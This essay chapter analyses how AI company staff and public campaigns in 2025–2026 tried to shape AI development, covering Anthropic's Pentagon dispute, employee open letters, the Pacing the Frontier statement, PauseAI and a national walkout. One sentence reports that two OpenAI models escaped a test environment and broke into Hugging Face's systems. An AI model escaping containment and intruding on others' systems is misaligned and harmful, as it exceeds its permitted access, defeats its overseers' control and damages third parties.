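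## What AI company staff and public campaigns have achieved

A company's staff are well placed to stop it from releasing a dangerous model, because they hear about the model before outsiders do and managers would struggle to run the company without them. The public has neither advantage, but it is far larger, and politicians need its votes. Both groups organised on a new scale in 2026, though the year's first big test began with a refusal by a company's management.

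### The two uses Anthropic refused

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The military was already running Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks, and Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million. The company was willing to help with intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but it insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

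Amodei said that AI was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with software that can build a profile of anyone from data the government can legally buy. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to do either thing, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. The second point is a serious argument because Anthropic is not an elected body.

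Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on 27 February to back down, and it refused. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked one designation and Trump's order, calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, reasoning that keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war mattered more than one company's financial losses. Anthropic could therefore keep selling to civilian agencies while the case continued, but not to the Pentagon.

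Refusing had some commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the deadline, as people who disliked the government's treatment of the company signed up. But the refusal did not stop the military from getting AI, because other companies were willing to supply it.

### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon too. Before the deadline, some of their staff published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. They asked both companies' leaders to refuse the same two uses. By early March almost 900 people had signed, about 800 of them at Google.

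The signatories had correctly identified the problem of trust that defeated the socialist parties in 1914. But knowing what other staff thought did not let them predict what their executives would do. Altman had said that he shared Anthropic's two limits. On the night of 27 February he announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said that existing law, its own technical safeguards and the contract terms would protect the limits.

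Many customers and some staff were furious. Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned anyway. More than 30 staff of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the lawsuit by Anthropic, a competitor of both companies.

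Google's staff had less success. In late April more than 600 of them asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within a day the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for the two disputed uses, but gave Google no veto.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse and promise not to build AI for weapons. Palantir, a defence software company, took over much of the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

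By 2026 military work was worth more to Google, its rivals were already doing it, and the government had just shown how it would treat a company that refused. Managers can ignore a petition without consequence, but not a strike or a wave of resignations. Staff at Google DeepMind in London voted in May to seek recognition for a union, partly because of military contracts, and a union could at least organise a refusal to work.

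### Pacing the Frontier

Staff at the same companies made a different kind of request on 28 July, when 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

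The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to stop work themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one, with a third party checking that every company kept to it.

Unusually senior people signed, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

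The number of signatories passed 1,200 within two days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a rough count of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

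Most staff therefore did not sign, although Mowshowitz notes that well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the full launch-day list, which includes nobody from a Chinese laboratory. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 are anonymous, but the list gives their employers too.

The endorsements made the statement more prominent but less of a challenge to the companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff who disagreed with their managers had written "We Will Not Be Divided", but in July staff and managers together asked for something that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. This request makes sense when each company fears that the others will race ahead, but it puts no pressure on the companies.

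A reader of Mowshowitz's article made a related criticism, arguing that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on the employer. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired, and he was back within days. They could risk the threat because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The reader thought the Pacing signatories, who were trying to change government policy, would have no more influence than the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such statements are very useful because officials know they are not experts and need political cover before they act.

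Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development stopped, thought the wording was far too soft. He objected to the word "pace" and to opening with the promise of a "dramatically better future" before mentioning any danger. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought that a demand to stop would have lost many of the signatories. He is probably right, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many staff would support a halt.

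Some signatories went further individually. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in September that AI might kill everyone and that the companies needed to slow down. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives.

### The White House's answer

Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. The clearest public answer came in September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, when Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*,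 2026).

Trump was answering the executives, not the staff letter, but he rejected the idea behind both. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and that his allies think the companies' warnings are overblown or self-serving. She describes Congress as divided and inactive.

The chief executives and chief scientists of AI companies, along with more than a thousand of their staff, had asked the government for help in slowing down, and it refused. This suggests that AI companies do not hold all the power. They could have slowed their own work without the President's permission, but they had no way to make sure that their rivals did the same.

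### PauseAI

The staff letters could not show politicians that voters cared. PauseAI, a protest movement that wants a treaty to halt training of the most powerful AI models, is trying to do that. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023 with a chat server. It now has a small paid team, groups in more than 15 countries, and a few thousand supporters and volunteers.

Da Rui and Fournes, two of PauseAI's leaders, say in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group has done all this on less than $600,000 in three years. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. They were appealing for money because PauseAI's funds would last only until October, so they had reason to present its record well. Even so, its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people, and they call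 it the biggest AI safety protest to that date.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a global pause needs five things:

1. Enough visible public support that leaders gain by signing.
2. Agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible course.
3. Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive.
4. A technical and legal framework that is ready to use.
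5. The ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action.

They see the first, third and fifth as PauseAI's job and leave the others to scientists and policy organisations. The plan resembles Leicht's advice to prepare for a crisis, except that PauseAI would get a crowd ready while others drafted the text.

PauseAI is weakest on the third condition. It has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. The movement is therefore best established in Britain, France, Germany and Australia, none of which can stop the leading companies alone. Da Rui and Fournes hope one of these countries will convene the talks, as Britain did with its 2023 summit, while domestic pressure leads others to join.

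### Declarations and a walkout

Collecting signatures is much easier than getting people to protest in the street. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

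Very few signatories of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence, worked at the companies that would have to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in the leadership. It found nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud division. Among company leaders, the exception was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai. Nine months after those fifteen people at the three American laboratories signed, more than a thousand signed a request for the option to slow down.

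*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for a similar ban, along with off-switches for powerful systems and legal liability for AI companies. More than 40 groups endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. Few other causes could unite these groups, which makes it hard for either American party to dismiss the declaration as the other's project. But endorsement does not oblige any of them to take further action, such as a strike.

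Irreplaceable, a group launched in August 2026 by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, tried to turn this kind of support into action by calling a national walkout for 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people attended the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

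The walkout had 18 partner organisations, including the country's largest nurses' union, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Two dozen people is a very small crowd for a coalition that size, even on a working Tuesday. But the campaign was only two months old, and its ability to hold rallies in 50 places at once has some value.

On Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page, the organisers compare themselves to the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which probably made Ronald Reagan keener to negotiate but never won the freeze it asked for. Up to a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, and the walkout's organisers say that Washington and Moscow then stepped back from the brink. Voters in eight states backed a freeze that November, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983, but the United States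 began putting new missiles in Europe later that year. The two governments agreed to scrap those missiles in 1987, but by then Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. The Central Park crowd was thousands of times larger than any that has yet marched over AI.

### Whether public opinion matters

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that public opinion has much effect on a decision this technical, made by so few people. Da Rui and Fournes disagree, citing their conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, told them that she agreed with them but needed more public support. They argue that a good briefing changes what a politician believes, but that it takes letters from voters to make acting on that belief politically safe.

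Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who lose clients if they lose money when others don't. A politician who warns about AI too early takes a similar risk by standing alone, and a visible movement reduces that risk.

This account of politicians is believable, but one conversation is weak evidence for it, and Bricmont may have just been polite. The American case also shows the account's limits. By September 2026 a large part of the industry was openly worried, and members of both parties had less reason than ever to fear standing alone, but the President still refused.

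Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments restricted human cloning without any mass movement. They say AI is different because companies and governments have so much more to gain from continuing to develop it. That is true, but it is also the best reason to doubt that a movement can win. Local opponents of data centres have had more success, but they were asking for something that local councils could grant.

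### Co-option and drift

Some critics accept that a movement could become powerful, but worry that experienced politicians and companies may be better at directing large numbers of frightened voters than the volunteers who organized them. Their example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and merchants campaigned against the railways. Some historians argue that the railways learned to use the commission to limit competition. In an AI version, the leading companies would help write the licensing rules, exempt their own "safety research", and use the rules to shut out everyone else.

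The Pacing statement partly supports this worry, because the companies that endorsed it would be obvious candidates for any body that set the pace. Their support does not make the request wrong, since any workable agreement would need their cooperation, just as the NIH's guidelines needed the biologists'. A movement that wants to avoid this outcome has to care about the details of the rules, but PauseAI mostly leaves policy writing to others.

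PauseAI relies on organisational defences. Every national group signs a charter and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw a group's right to use the name. Da Rui and Fournes also want one simple public demand, so that people notice if somebody tries to change it. These rules should keep local groups from departing from PauseAI's aims, but they do less to protect the central organisation from capture. The Communist International showed how much damage a captured centre can do when its branches have to obey it, though PauseAI's branches have far more freedom and can leave.

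The movement could also turn into general hostility to AI. Protesters in San Francisco carried signs about elected power and about water for data centres. Irreplaceable's organisers accuse the companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities, as well as risking human extinction. A coalition with this many complaints can recruit far more people. But, as with the objections to data centres, a government could address many of these complaints without restricting the training of powerful models.

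For this reason, Da Rui and Fournes refuse to build on general anger at AI. They also fear that violence could destroy the movement's legitimacy, and they publicly disown anyone who advocates it. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. PauseAI condemned the attack and confirmed that the suspect had been a member of its public chat server.

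### A pause in one country

The most common objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI. PauseAI's formal answer is that it wants a binding treaty, not a pause by one country. Da Rui and Fournes add that talk of an unstoppable race helps cause one, and that Chinese experts worry more about AI risks than Americans think. Leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and in 2025 the Chinese government's AI safety framework listed loss of human control among the dangers.

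This addresses what PauseAI asks for, but movements do not always get what they ask for. Pressure works on governments that have to face voters. If the campaign succeeded in Washington and had no equivalent in Beijing, the most likely result would be a domestic freeze, roughly what Irreplaceable demands. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the Pacing statement, fears the opposite, a race that every country loses.

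A Chinese PauseAI would be very hard to organise. Independent associations in China need official approval, and since 2017 the police have supervised foreign charities there. The nuclear freeze campaign faced the same problem in 1982. That June, a few people in Moscow founded an independent group to build trust between the Soviet Union and the United States. The authorities arrested or harassed its members and put one founder in a psychiatric hospital. Western marchers' allies in Moscow could not put any pressure on the Kremlin.

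Chinese officials have their own plans for governing AI. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026). China also signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit, so it has not rejected cooperation with the West on safety.

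Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right, only a government can make the decisive threat, and campaigners would have to persuade Washington to make it for the sake of a slowdown that the President does not want.

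### Staff and campaigners on the four powers

The table applies this test to the events of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's management is not a citizens' movement and is included only for comparison.

| | Set a rule | See whether it is kept | Penalise a breach | Hold out against a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's management | Yes, for its own models | Partly | Yes, by withholding the model | Yes in the Pentagon dispute, at the cost of military sales |
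| Company staff | Only by persuading managers | Yes, inside their own company | By resigning together, which they have not done over safety | Hardly tested |
| Public campaigns | No | Only from what others disclose | With votes and bad publicity | They can keep protesting in democracies |

The company scores best because it owns what the government wanted. Even so, when the government ordered it in June to cut off foreign users, it complied within hours.

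Staff have the third power in principle but may lose it. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Mowshowitz expects employees' leverage to shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and urges them to organise while they still have it. A mass resignation over safety would also take the people who care most about safety out of the company, and the staff who stayed could finish the model.

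Monitoring would require less sacrifice from AI company staff. British workers in 1920 reported suspicious munitions shipments to the Council of Action, and staff could report training runs, skipped safety tests and breaches of published promises in the same way. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not protect those who take the same information to a campaign.
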